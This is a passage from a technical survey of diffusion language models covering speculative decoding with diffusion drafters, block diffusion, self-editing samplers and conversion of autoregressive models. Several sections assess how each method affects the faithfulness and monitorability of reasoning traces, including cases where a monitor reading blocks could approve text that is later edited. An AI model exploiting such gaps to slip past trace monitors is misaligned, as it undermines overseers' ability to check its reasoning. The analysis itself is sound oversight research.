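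SpecDiff-2 gains roughly another 15% during generation by choosing among several drafts. A single denoising step gives a distribution for every position, so the sampler can draw these drafts with almost no extra computation. The verifier scores them all, and the sampler picks the one with the longest expected run of accepted tokens. The ordinary acceptance rule would no longer be valid, because the chosen draft doesn't follow q. Sandler and colleagues therefore use "greedy acceptance", which accepts a proposed token x with probability p(x) and otherwise draws from p with x removed. Despite its name, it works at any temperature. It is the exact but cruder rule with q set to 1, so the sampler can choose a draft by any criterion, as long as it does so before the random draws that decide acceptance. Choosing among several drafts makes up for some of the rule's lower acceptance rate.

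A drafter with 7 billion parameters takes a lot of memory and helps most when the verifier is very large. On competition maths, SpecDiff-2's speed-up was 4.62 with the 72-billion-parameter verifier and 3.65 with the 14-billion one. DEER uses a drafter of half a billion parameters and trains it in two stages. The first stage cuts the verifier's answers at random points, adds a separator, masks everything after it, and has the drafter fill in the rest. This teaches a model that normally uses the text on both sides of a gap to continue from the left alone. The second stage masks only the last 1 to 96 tokens and gives more weight to those nearest the cut, where a mistake wastes the most drafted tokens. On one code benchmark, the second stage raised the average number of accepted tokens from 5.38 to 6.58.

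Training is sensitive to how the masked tokens are weighted. Each masked token counted 1.01 times as much as the one after it, so in a stretch of 96 the first counted about two and a half times as much as the last. Training diverged with a factor of 1.05, which would make the first token count about a hundred times as much as the last over the same stretch.

DFlash also puts more weight on early positions. The BV Loss method of Kim and colleagues drops such hand-set weights and trains the drafter directly to maximise the number of tokens that block verification would keep. On grade-school maths with Qwen3-4B, this hardly changed the chance of keeping the first token of a DFlash draft, but it raised the chance of keeping at least eight tokens from 21.8% to 33.2%, and of keeping all 15 from 5.0% to 11.7%.

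The drafter trained this way matched the training text with its top guess at only 46.9% of positions, compared with 54.3% after standard training, yet the verifier kept about 20% more of its tokens. Accuracy gives equal credit to a correct guess that follows a wrong one, even though the verifier discards that guess. The drafter also did better under token-by-token verification and greedy decoding, so the benefit doesn't depend on verifying in blocks.

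### Putting some order back into the draft

DSpark addresses the independence of the guesses directly. It keeps the parallel DFlash drafter but adds a small component that picks the tokens from left to right. The drafter computes a score U_k(v) for every token v at position k, as before. The added component then adjusts the scores according to the token just chosen:

q_k(v) ∝ exp(U_k(v) + B(x_(k−1), v))

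B is in effect a large table of how well one token follows another, which DSpark stores in compressed form. If the sampler has picked "New", B makes "York" more likely and "Angeles" less likely. The sampler picks tokens one at a time, but each step is little more than a table lookup and adds at most 1.3% to the length of a cycle.

With this small amount of order, DSpark gained 16% to 18% more tokens per cycle than DFlash across three Qwen3 verifiers, and a two-layer DSpark drafter beat a five-layer DFlash drafter. DSpark's advantage grew with draft length, rising on maths from 16% for seven-token drafts to 30% for 15-token drafts. Giving the component a memory of all the earlier tokens in the draft added little, so most of the benefit came from using the previous token.

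The component also leaves the acceptance rule unchanged, because it draws tokens from left to right, which makes each q_k a proper distribution given the text before it.

On a busy server, checking a token that will probably be rejected takes capacity away from other users. DSpark therefore also estimates how likely each drafted token is to survive verification, and submits only part of the draft when the server is loaded. This can bias the output if the decision to check a token depends on that token. Suppose the verifier and the drafter both give A and B a 50% probability each. If the scheduler drops the draft whenever it contains A, the verifier draws a new token, which is B half the time. The output is then B 75% of the time, even though the verifier accepted every token it checked. Cheng, Yu and colleagues prevent this by having the scheduler extend the draft one token at a time and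 stop as soon as the expected throughput falls, so the decision to submit a token depends only on the tokens before it.

### Making use of rejected work

When the verifier rejects the third token of a draft, it has already computed hidden states for the later tokens. These states cannot be used to continue the text because they depend on the rejected token, but they may still be informative. Lee and colleagues found that 60% to 66% of the drafted tokens after the first rejection matched the verifier's top prediction at their position.

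After the verifier rejects a token, the rest of the old draft is often still right but in the wrong position. Suppose the drafter writes "The answer is 12", and the verifier replaces "answer" with "final". The new draft may then continue "answer is 12", one position later. ReAnchor runs the drafter from several of the rejected positions as well as from the new anchor, using the leftover hidden states as input. It attaches each extra piece to the new draft at a place where it fits, and the verifier checks the resulting tree of alternatives in one pass. ReAnchor needs no training and can extend a draft past the normal block, whereas running DFlash with longer blocks than it was trained on made acceptance worse.

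Under greedy decoding, ReAnchor made DFlash faster in all 32 combinations of verifier and benchmark, by 13.4% on average. At a temperature of 1, the average gain was 6.9%, but ReAnchor slowed DFlash in five combinations because the extra checking took more time than the extra tokens saved. All measurements were for one request at a time, when extra checking adds almost no time.

### How fast the methods are

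Most of the methods report results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. With greedy decoding, they are as follows:

| Method | Verifier | Tokens per cycle | Speed-up over the verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDiff-2 | Qwen2.5-72B | 6.98 | 4.98 |
| DEER | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.58 | 5.54 |
| DEER | Qwen3-8B | 5.00 | 3.30 |
| DFlash | Qwen3-8B | 6.50 | 5.14 |
| DFlash, measured by Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 6.49 | 4.43 |
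| DFlash with ReAnchor | Qwen3-8B | 7.52 | 5.05 |
| DSpark, measured by Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 5.94 | 4.14 |
| DSpark with ReAnchor | Qwen3-8B | 6.29 | 4.42 |

The two measurements of DFlash on Qwen3-8B give nearly the same number of tokens per cycle but different speed-ups, 5.14x and 4.43x. Speed-ups depend on the hardware, software and baseline, so small differences between papers mean little.

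The kind of text matters more. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, DFlash gained only 3.42 tokens per cycle with the same verifier, for a 2.40x speed-up. Reasoning traces fall in between. Chen, Liang and Liu report speed-ups of about 4.5x with greedy decoding and 3.9x at temperature 1, using Qwen3 in thinking mode and a drafter trained on reasoning traces.

Busy servers reduce these gains, and long texts can too. A busy server has less spare computing capacity, so DFlash's speed-up for Qwen3-8B on competition maths fell from 5.1 times with one request to 2.8 times with 32 at once. A drafter trained on contexts of about 4,000 tokens gained 4.53 tokens per cycle on short government reports but only 2.09 at 32,000 tokens. Fine-tuning on 1,600 long examples raised the long-text figure to 3.56.

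DSpark has the strongest evidence from real use. DeepSeek ran it on live traffic for its V4 models, and each user's text arrived 57% to 85% faster than with DeepSeek's previous drafting method, at the same total throughput. The gain over plain AR decoding, which uses no drafter, would be larger.

### What the reader of the trace gets

For the trace, what matters is whether each method leaves the verifier alone and uses an exact rule:

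| Method | Verifier's weights | Acceptance rule | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDiff | Unchanged | Ordinary | Yes, with one denoising step |
| SpecDiff-2 | Unchanged | Greedy acceptance | Yes |
| DEER | Unchanged | Ordinary | Yes, if it handles rejections correctly |
| DFlash | Unchanged | Ordinary | Yes |
| DSpark | Unchanged | Ordinary, on part of the draft | Yes, if the scheduler doesn't look ahead |
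| BV Loss | Unchanged | Block verification | Yes |
| ReAnchor | Unchanged | Match with tokens drawn from the verifier | Yes |

DEER's printed algorithm replaces a rejected token and continues with the same draft. Keeping the later tokens is legitimate because the drafted tokens don't depend on one another, but the verifier computed their probabilities with the rejected token in place. The procedure is therefore exact only if the verifier runs again on the corrected text, or if the program stops at the first rejection as usual. Cheng, Yang and colleagues say that they use strict rejection sampling and report no accuracy scores for that reason. Sandler and colleagues also omit measures of text quality because their method is lossless. In both cases, the assurance that quality is preserved depends on the proof and the code being correct.

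For DFlash, *DynaDFlash* (2026), which adds a small gate to its drafter, confirms that the rule is exact.

If these conditions hold, the trace is the reference model's own, written left to right. Rejected drafts are another network's guesses about what the reference model will write. They don't enter the context of any later token, and they aren't part of the reference model's reasoning. If the drafter proposes "delete the logs" and the verifier rejects it at the first word, the reference model didn't have that thought and suppress it. A monitoring system should therefore read the text after verification, since an earlier log would include sentences that the reference model never wrote.

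ReAnchor carries hidden states from rejected text into the next cycle, but only the drafter receives them. Like anything else that shapes a draft, they don't affect the output distribution. The hidden states that DFlash takes from the verifier don't affect it either, and they give the reference model no extra channel for unwritten reasoning.

Rejected drafts might still interest a researcher. Since the drafter reads the verifier's hidden states, a draft that contains the answer to a problem well before the written reasoning reaches it could be weak evidence that the verifier had already determined the answer. The evidence is weak because the drafter might have produced the answer on its own.

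When reasoning has a time limit, a lossless hybrid produces longer traces than its reference model, although it still draws each token from the same distribution. Sandler and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B 15 seconds to reason about maths problems before telling it to wrap up. Its accuracy was 63% higher with SpecDiff-2 than without it, because the model could write more reasoning in that time.

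## How much left-to-right order does block diffusion keep?

A diffusion drafter doesn't change the distribution of the finished text, because an AR model accepts or rejects its tokens. Block diffusion has no such check, so the diffusion model's tokens are the output. It keeps only the left-to-right order of the blocks from the AR design. The model finishes one block before it starts the next, but it can fill the positions inside a block in any order.

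Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues developed block diffusion (*Block Diffusion*, 2025) to fix several weaknesses of earlier diffusion language models. Most could write only fixed-length texts, none could reuse a key-value cache in the ordinary way, and they predicted text less accurately than AR models.

### The chain rule over blocks

Cut a text of L tokens into B blocks of K tokens each. Block diffusion then computes

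log p(x) = Σ_b log p(x^b | x^1, …, x^(b−1))

where x^b is the whole b-th block. This is the chain rule again, with blocks in place of tokens. An AR model can compute each of its terms directly, because the next token has only as many possible values as the vocabulary has entries. A block of K tokens has far too many possible contents to list, so a masked diffusion process models each term instead, conditioning throughout on all the finished blocks.

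The block size K determines how much left-to-right order the model keeps. With K = 1 the model is autoregressive, and with K = L, the length of the whole text, it is an ordinary diffusion model. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes a training method that treats an AR model as a block diffusion model with one-token blocks, enlarges the blocks in stages to 4,096 tokens, and then shrinks them to a size such as 32.

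### Training on two copies of the text

Training needs every block in two forms. The network can only learn to fill a block if some of it is masked, but the later blocks need the same block complete, as context. Arriola and colleagues therefore put a noisy copy of the whole text next to a clean copy and process both in one pass. Each block in the noisy copy has its own random mask rate. An attention mask, which specifies which tokens can draw on which others, keeps the copies from mixing in the wrong way:

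| Token | Draws on the noisy copy of | Draws on the clean copy of |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, in block b | Block b | All blocks before b |
| Clean, in block b | Nothing | Block b and all blocks before it |

Suppose six words are split into blocks of two, "The train / leaves at / noon today", and the noisy copy is "The ___ / ___ ___ / ___ today". To predict "noon", the network can use the clean words "The train leaves at" and the word "today" from the noisy copy. So a prediction can use words to its right, but only within the same block. To predict "leaves" and "at", the network has only "The train". It can't use the clean copy of "leaves at" here because that contains the answer.

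The training loss adds up the errors on the masked tokens:

loss = Σ_b E_t [ (1/t) · Σ_(masked i in b) −log p(x_i | noisy block b, clean blocks before b) ]

Here t is the block's mask rate, which training draws uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is an upper bound on −log p(x), so perplexities for diffusion models are usually upper bounds too. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.)

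Doubling the input slows training compared with ordinary diffusion, but by less than a factor of two. To save time, Arriola and colleagues trained with a single full-length block for 850,000 steps and switched to smaller blocks for the last 150,000.

### Writing with a cache of finished blocks

The sampler adds K masks after the finished text and runs denoising steps until it has filled them all. The network then makes one more pass over the completed block to compute its keys and values for the cache. Those from the denoising steps can't be reused because they were computed while the block still contained masks. Since no block attends to later ones, the cache stays valid, as in an AR model.

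This also removes the fixed length, because the sampler can keep adding blocks until the model writes an end-of-text token. Arriola and colleagues trained their models on stretches of 1,024 tokens, but the longest of 500 samples had 9,982. An earlier diffusion model, SEDD, could not go beyond 1,024. Open-ended reasoning traces need a flexible length, so developers have a practical reason to write blocks from left to right even if they don't care about monitoring.

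### The test with blocks of one token

With blocks of one token, block diffusion should match an AR model exactly. The token is masked with probability t, and its loss is weighted by 1/t when it is masked. The two factors cancel, so the expected loss is −log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)), the ordinary AR loss.

In practice, the two didn't match at first. On LM1B, a standard collection of single sentences, the AR model had a perplexity of 22.88 and the block diffusion model 25.56. The losses are equal only on average, and the diffusion loss is a much noisier estimate of that average. Half the tokens are unmasked and provide no training signal, while a token masked at a rate of 2% is weighted by a factor of 50.

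Arriola and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They first trained an AR model with batches of random size to imitate the missing tokens, and it got a perplexity of 24.37. The missing tokens therefore account for a little over half of the gap, and the uneven weights may account for the rest. They then changed the noise schedule so that it always masked every token. The variance of the loss fell from 1.52 to 0.11, and perplexity fell to 22.88, the same as the AR model's. With this schedule the diffusion loss is the AR loss, so the match confirms that the theory and the code are right, but it doesn't show that diffusion can equal AR prediction when the blocks are larger.

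### Larger blocks predict less well

For larger blocks, the schedule can't mask everything, because the model has to learn to fill a block that is already half full. The best compromise was to avoid extreme mask rates. Blocks of four did best with rates between 45% and 95%, which lowered perplexity from 30.18 to 29.21 in a short fine-tuning run. For blocks of 16, rates between 30% and 80% lowered it from 31.72 to 31.12. These gains are small next to the gap that remains after full training:

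| Model | Perplexity on LM1B | Perplexity on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| AR | 22.83 | 17.54 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 4 | 28.23 | 20.73 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 8 | 29.83 | 21.68 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 16 | 30.60 | 22.27 |
| Masked diffusion over the whole text | 31.78 | 22.98 |

On both collections, blocks of four tokens close about 40% of the gap between full diffusion and AR, and blocks of 16 close about 13%. Most of the accuracy loss therefore occurs as block size increases from one token to four.

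A likely reason is that the network has to learn many token orders and divide its capacity among them. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Diffusion Models* that the masked diffusion loss is equivalent to the chain-rule loss averaged over every possible order of the tokens. A block of four tokens has 24 orders and a block of 16 has about 21 trillion, whereas an AR model trains on only one.

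These perplexities don't include the independence error that produced "New Angeles", because the loss is calculated as if there were so many denoising steps that tokens appeared one at a time. The paper's generation tests also used about one pass per token. Under GPT-2 Large, an older AR model used to score the samples, the AR samples had a perplexity of 14.1, compared with 25.7 for blocks of four, 33.4 for blocks of 16 and 46.8 for full diffusion.

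The models in these tests had only 110 million parameters, so the figures are a starting point. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a block diffusion model with 100 billion parameters. In its more careful setting, the model averaged 73.5 over 33 benchmarks and generated 3.64 tokens per forward pass. The AR models it was compared with, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Ling-flash-2.0, averaged 73.1 and 71.5. These are the developers' own measurements, and the models differ in size and training, but block diffusion has reached similar scores despite the earlier perplexity gap.

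### What a block boundary fixes

Once the model finishes a block, its words and their cached keys and values are fixed, and they can't depend on anything in a later block. For example, a reason in the fifth block can't depend on an answer that the model writes in the ninth. Block diffusion therefore keeps the left-to-right constraint of AR models between blocks, but not between tokens within a block.

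Block diffusion does not keep left-to-right order inside a block. Suppose one block contains "Three shirts at $12 cost $36, so with $4 postage the total is $40." An autoregressive model writes 36 before 40. A block diffusion sampler that starts with its most confident predictions may write 40 first and then choose 36 to fit it, and the finished sentence would look the same.

In the design of Arriola and colleagues, the sampler never puts a mask back over a word. Each word is therefore final as soon as it appears, even if there are still gaps to its left. What matters to someone reading from the left is when a whole stretch becomes final, which could be called a commitment point. The number of these points in a trace of 1,024 tokens depends on the block size:

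| Block size | Commitment points | Share of all token pairs with a fixed order | Share of neighbouring pairs with a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 256 | 99.7% | 24.9% |
| 32 | 32 | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| 256 | 4 | 75.1% | 0.3% |

Block diffusion keeps the left-to-right order of distant tokens but not of most nearby ones, because two tokens have a fixed order only if they are in different blocks. With blocks of 32, nearly all pairs of tokens in the trace have a fixed order (third column), but almost no adjacent pairs do (last column).

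How much this matters depends on the length of a reasoning step. At a typical three-quarters of a word per token, a block of 32 tokens holds about 24 words, roughly a sentence. A reader of such a trace still knows that the model settled the text in order, about a sentence at a time. A block of 256 tokens holds about 190 words, enough for a short argument and its conclusion. DiffusionGemma uses a canvas of this size, and according to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, any position on it can change until the model finalises it.

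### Trained in blocks, or only decoded in blocks

Some models generate text in blocks even though their training didn't require it. LLaDA, the 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model that Nie and colleagues trained from scratch, is fully bidirectional, so every position can draw on every other. But for the instruction-tuned version, the sampler can divide the answer into blocks and fill them from left to right, which is called semi-autoregressive decoding.

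Decoding in blocks helped because it offset a side effect of the training data. Short answers had been padded with end-of-text tokens, so the network learned to predict those tokens very confidently. A sampler that always chose the most confident positions then wrote far too many of them, which decoding in blocks prevented. For the base model, whose training had no such padding, blocks made little difference.

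In LLaDA, the left-to-right order is a sampler setting, so an operator could turn it off and run the same weights over the whole answer at once. In a model trained in blocks, the order is part of the attention mask, and the network has never learned to use text from later blocks.

The two also compute differently, even when they commit text in the same order. While LLaDA's sampler fills the third block, the network recomputes its representations of the first two with the third in view. This changes the keys and values for those blocks, even though their words are fixed. LLaDA also starts with masks for the entire answer, which contain no words but give the network information about how much space is left.

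*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents iLLaDA, a newer version that drops the preset length. The model is still fully bidirectional and trained without blocks, but its sampler adds one block of masks at a time and stops when a finished block contains an end-of-text token. To make this work, the developers ended each training answer with a single end-of-text token instead of padding.

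Training in blocks seems to help a model write in blocks. Arriola and colleagues generated texts of 2,048 tokens and measured their perplexity with GPT-2 Large. Texts from their models trained with blocks of 16 tokens scored 31.5, while texts from MDLM, an ordinary masked diffusion model that used blocks only for decoding, scored 41.3. The comparison is loose because the models also differed in their noise schedules.

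A model's name isn't enough to tell a reader the order of its trace. The LLaDA family includes both bidirectional models decoded in blocks and models trained in blocks. For the bidirectional ones, the reader also needs to know how the operator set the sampler.

### Models that rewrite what they have written

A block boundary is useful to a reader only if the model doesn't change finished text. The original LLaDA doesn't. Its samplers apply "remasking" only to guesses from the current step that they don't keep, so words from earlier steps don't change. iLLaDA works the same way.

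LLaDA2.1 does rewrite its own words. In each denoising step, its sampler applies two rules, where v_i is the network's top choice for position i:

- If position i is masked and p(v_i) > τ_mask, write v_i.
- If position i holds some other word and p(v_i) > τ_edit, replace that word with v_i.

After writing "New Angeles", the sampler can change "Angeles" to "York" once the network gives "York" a high enough probability. Bie and colleagues trained the model to make such corrections by replacing some tokens with random ones, in addition to masking, and having it recover the originals.

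Editing makes it safer to write quickly because the model can correct wrong guesses later. With a low τ_mask, the 100-billion-parameter model produced 5.93 tokens per pass and averaged 72.3 on the benchmarks, compared with 3.08 tokens per pass and an average of 72.4 for LLaDA2.0.

In the basic setting, edits happen only inside the current block, before it becomes final. The commitment points therefore stay where they were, although a word can now influence its neighbours and then be edited out. LLaDA2.1 also has an option called Multiple Block Editing, which revises earlier blocks based on newer ones, so a completed block may still change. If edits can reach any earlier block, a trace of 1,024 tokens has only one commitment point, at the end.

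In the fast setting, the option raised the large model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.7 to 72.7 but reduced tokens per pass from 5.82 to 5.14. Its score on the AIME 2025 math competition rose from 63.3% to 70.0%, which is only two more of the 30 problems. The small model's average rose less, from 57.6 to 58.2.

A monitor that reads each block as it arrives could approve a sentence that the model later changes. It would have to reread the finished text, and it would need a log to see the earlier versions.

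The next model in the series edits more freely. Its model card, inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2 flash*, describes DELETE and INSERT tokens that let decoding remove redundant text and make room for new words, so words can move as well as change. Akicou's *LLaDA2.2-flash GGUF*, a repackaged copy of the weights, lists the model's block length as 32.

### Order without fixed blocks

Block size controls both how many tokens the model can fill at once and how strictly it follows reading order. *Set Diffusion* (Arriola and Kuleshov, 2026) separates the two. Its model generates text as a series of sets of positions, which can have any size and lie anywhere in the text. AR generation, block diffusion and full diffusion are special cases of this.

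The method chooses the sets by giving each position a random reveal time and filling the positions in order of those times. Positions whose times round to the same value form one set. If the times tend to be earlier on the left, the model writes roughly from left to right, as if through a sliding window. Here too, the model predicts more accurately when it follows reading order more closely, but a looser order lets it fill more positions at once and makes it better at inserting text into gaps.

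Each word in this model attends only to words generated in its own set or earlier sets, wherever they are in the text, so the software can update the cache after every step. No word changes after the model commits it. But unless the reveal times enforce a strict order, a word can be final before all the words to its left are. To know which words depended on which, an operator would have to record the order in which the sets appeared.

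### No AR model to compare with

None of these designs preserves the distribution of an AR reference model, unless the block size is one and the model is itself autoregressive. Even a block diffusion model that began as an AR model has new weights and no verifier. The three questions from the discussion of lossless methods have these answers:

| Method | Follows a named AR reference model? | Commits text left to right? | Carries anything else between steps? |
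|---|---|---|---|
| Block diffusion as in Arriola and colleagues | No | Yes, by the block | No |
| LLaDA or iLLaDA, decoded in blocks | No | Yes, by the block | No |
| LLaDA2.1, editing only the current block | No | Yes, by the block | Yes, words that it later replaces |
| LLaDA2.1, editing earlier blocks too | No | No | Yes, words that it later replaces |
| Set diffusion with a left-to-right tendency | No | Only roughly | No |

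Running the model strictly from left to right, one token per pass, defines an AR distribution, but the usual sampler doesn't follow it, so it isn't an exact reference for the sampled text. A trained network's predictions in different orders don't agree exactly, and filling several positions at once adds error because the sampler treats them as independent. The distribution of the text therefore depends on the block size, the number of steps and the confidence thresholds, as well as on the weights.

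The effect can be large. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1 scored 84.2 with its fast thresholds and 88.9 with its careful ones. Anyone measuring how often a monitor flags a block diffusion model's traces would have to repeat the measurement whenever the operator changes the decoding settings.

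## What changes when an autoregressive model is converted into a diffusion model?

Developers build many diffusion language models by taking a trained AR network, letting each token attend to the tokens on its right, and training the network further until it can restore corrupted text. This conversion changes the network's weights, and the original model does not verify the new one's output. The converted model still writes fluent reasoning in ordinary language, so a reader could easily mistake its trace for the original model's.

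### Why developers convert

Training from scratch is expensive, and much of what a language model learns, such as grammar, facts and arithmetic, depends little on the order in which it writes. In *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models*, Gong, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) turned GPT-2 and LLaMA models into diffusion models called DiffuGPT and DiffuLLaMA, using fewer than 200 billion tokens of extra training. The largest had 7 billion parameters.

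Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, built on this recipe to convert Qwen2.5-7B, an AR model trained on 18 trillion tokens, by training it on another 580 billion. Dream beat LLaDA on all 16 benchmarks in their comparison of base models, although LLaDA had trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. The comparison favours conversion because Dream also benefits from Qwen's original training, but anyone who downloads Qwen can use it without repeating that training.

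Ye and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with two diffusion models of about a billion parameters, one started from Llama 3.2 and the other from random weights. Both trained on 200 billion tokens. The converted model's loss started high because its layers had not been trained to use words to the right of each position, but it stayed below the other model's loss throughout.

### Opening the attention mask

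The first change is to the causal mask, which Gong and colleagues removed gradually. *UNIFUSION* (2026), a later method that converts AR models to uniform-noise diffusion, uses this schedule at training update k:

γ_k = min(1, k/K)

Token i can always attend to token j if j ≤ i. If j > i, it can do so with probability γ_k.

With K = 10,000, for example, a quarter of the forbidden links are open after 2,500 updates, and all of them are open after 10,000. Generation then uses fully bidirectional attention.

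Other developers remove the causal mask in one step. *TESS 2* (2025) switched to full bidirectional attention because it worked better in pilot runs. For models that will write in blocks, *From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) describes a third method, in which blocks start at one token and grow during training, much as they do in LLaDA2.0.

The same paper compares the three approaches on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and openPangu-7B, with about 30 billion tokens of training and a final block size of 32. Growing the blocks gave the best average score on all three models, with the largest gains in maths and code. One likely reason is that the model can generate text at every intermediate block size, whereas it will never again use a randomly half-open mask.

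For the trace, this step matters most, because reasons within the open region can now depend on an answer written after them.

### Shifting the outputs

An autoregressive network's output at each position predicts the next token, whereas an ordinary masked diffusion model predicts each masked token at that token's own position. Converting an autoregressive model into a diffusion model of this kind would shift every prediction by one position, which would disrupt much of what the network has learned.

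Gong and colleagues avoided this by leaving the outputs where they were. Suppose the text is "The train ___ at noon". The converted model predicts the missing third word from the second position, which holds "train". The AR model already used that position to predict what follows "The train", and the open attention mask now lets the prediction draw on "at noon" as well. If the second word is also missing, the model must predict the third word from a position that holds a mask token, which AR training hasn't prepared it to do.

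*TESS 2* describes the shift as theoretically equivalent to ordinary diffusion but quicker to train. Dream and *UNIFUSION* use it too. The shift originates in AR models, but it only determines where the prediction for each position comes from. The sampler can still fill the positions in any order, so the model doesn't have to write from left to right.

### Training on corrupted text

The network then trains on text with some of its tokens masked or replaced, using the kind of loss described earlier for masked diffusion. AR training already covers a special case of this task, where everything after a certain point is missing. Conversion adds cases where a gap has visible text on both sides, and cases where the model has to fill several gaps at once.

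Dream adjusts the loss to the difficulty of each gap. It weights a masked token at position n by

w_n = ½ · Σ_(visible i) p(1 − p)^(|n − i| − 1)

so visible words nearby count for more than distant ones. If p is 0.5, a mask between two visible words has a weight of at least 0.5, while a mask whose nearest visible words are five places away on each side has a weight of at most 0.06. Training therefore concentrates on gaps that the surrounding words can help to fill.

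The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affects how much of the AR model survives. Ye and colleagues found that a high rate quickly damaged the left-to-right knowledge in the starting weights and a very low one slowed diffusion learning, so they had to tune the rate to keep the benefit of the AR start.

### Dream compared with Qwen

Dream has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-7B, so their scores give a fairly direct view of what conversion changed:

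| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream 7B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.9 | 69.5 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 63.9 | 57.9 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 78.9 | 77.2 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Basic programs (MBPP) | 63.6 | 56.2 |
| Science questions (ARC-C) | 51.5 | 59.8 |
| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | 6.2 | 16.0 |
| Small Sudoku grids | 21.0 | 81.0 |

Dream scored lower than Qwen on eight of the 16 benchmarks and higher on the other eight. Ye and colleagues attribute the large gains on puzzles to diffusion, and LLaDA's results support this explanation, since LLaDA also beat Qwen on the puzzles. Some of the other changes could come from the 580 billion tokens of new data.

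Conversion can change the reasoning itself. In one of their Countdown examples, the task was to combine 81, 84, 82 and 42 to make 41. Qwen wrote "84-81=3, 82-42=40" and got stuck at 40/3. Dream wrote "82-81=1, 84-1=83, 83-42=41". With bidirectional attention, the last line of a solution can influence the first, which probably helps with puzzles like this.

The chat versions are much further apart. Dream scored 39.2 on competition maths and Qwen scored 75.5. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Dream on 1.8 million examples, whereas Qwen's chat version was also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Anyone who converts a base model has to repeat this later training.

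### What the 2026 methods keep

Several methods from 2026 try to preserve more of the AR model and so need less training. They preserve different things, and only one keeps the left-to-right order of writing.

*From AR to Diffusion* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the causal mask, so each position still attends only to itself and the positions before it. Its method, FLUID, trains openPangu-Embedded-7B to fill a run of up to 16 masked positions, and a small added network predicts how long the next run should be. In each pass, the sampler always accepts the first token of the run, then advances through the following ones until it reaches one with low confidence. It can also fill in confident guesses beyond that point, but these can't influence anything to their left.

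As in AR text, no word in a FLUID trace can therefore depend on a later one. But the trace differs from openPangu's because the weights are different and tokens chosen in the same pass don't depend on each other, so "New Angeles" is still possible. FLUID trains its main network with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices. Removing these matrices would restore openPangu exactly, but FLUID doesn't use the original model to check its text.

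Training FLUID used 2.7 billion tokens and about 320 GPU-hours. Much of the training text consisted of openPangu's own answers, which should help preserve its style. FLUID scored 91.9 on GSM8K and 60.4 on HumanEval. Ma and colleagues compare these scores with those of other models but give none for openPangu, so the effect of conversion on performance is unknown.

Ma and colleagues compared causal and bidirectional attention in otherwise similar conversions. With fixed blocks of 16, causal attention scored 90.6 on GSM8K and 54.9 on HumanEval, compared with 82.0 and 42.2 for bidirectional attention. They conclude that noisy words to the right disrupt chains of reasoning. But 2.7 billion tokens is very little training for learning a new attention pattern, and Dream had about 200 times as much. The result may mainly show that keeping causal attention takes less training than learning bidirectional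 attention.

Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, open the mask fully but try to keep the network's internal representations. They run a frozen copy of the AR model on the clean text while the converted model works on the masked version. At every layer, an extra loss pulls the converted model's hidden states towards those of the frozen copy:

loss = denoising loss + 10 · average of (1 − cosine similarity)

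Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. At a masked position, the frozen copy receives the missing word as input and the converted model doesn't, so the converted model has to infer a representation as well as a word.

Peng and colleagues tested the converted models on HumanEval, counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts worked. With plain conversion, Qwen3-0.6B solved 24.9% of the problems and Qwen3-1.7B solved 31.1%. Adding the extra loss term raised these figures to 31.0% and 40.5%. Because these gains are measured against plain conversion, they don't show how much worse the converted models are than the original Qwen3 models.

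The method can work with less text. The full training set had about 50 billion tokens, and Peng and colleagues report that a random subset of 0.8 billion could do better. But they kept the number of training steps the same, so the model saw the smaller set many times over, and training on it didn't use less computation.

If conversion does preserve the representations, some tools for reading an AR model's internal states might also work on the converted model. But the loss doesn't preserve the order in which the text is generated, and similar hidden states can give different token probabilities because the converted model works from different context.

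*PreDiff-LM* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the attention mask in two. Prompt tokens attend causally, as they did in the AR model, while answer tokens attend to the whole prompt and to one another. The unfinished answer therefore can't affect how the network processes the prompt.

Yao and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Medium, a small, old AR model, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Training ran for 90,000 steps, or about 5.9 billion tokens including repeats. The divided mask gave a perplexity of 28.7, compared with 34.1 for a fully open one. An AR copy of GPT-2 Medium that they fine-tuned on the same articles reached 18.9, so conversion still made perplexity much worse. The gap shrank as model size increased, from 14.1 points at the smallest size to 2.0 at about 780 million parameters.

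Their results also cast some doubt on the early claims for DiffuGPT. Yu and colleagues say the 355-million-parameter version outperformed the original GPT-2 on most tasks, but DiffuGPT trailed GPT-2 Medium in all four of Yao and colleagues' downstream tests. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, DiffuGPT scored 38.6 and GPT-2 Medium scored 55.4.

PreDiff-LM keeps the causal order outside the answer, where it is less useful to someone reading the trace. The reasoning is in the answer, and any word there can depend on any other.

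| Method | Starting model | Conversion data, in tokens | What it keeps besides the weights it starts from | Can a word depend on later ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuLLaMA | LLaMA | Under 200 billion | Position of the outputs | Yes |
| Dream | Qwen2.5-7B | 580 billion | Position of the outputs | Yes |
| FLUID | openPangu-Embedded-7B | 2.7 billion | Causal attention | No |
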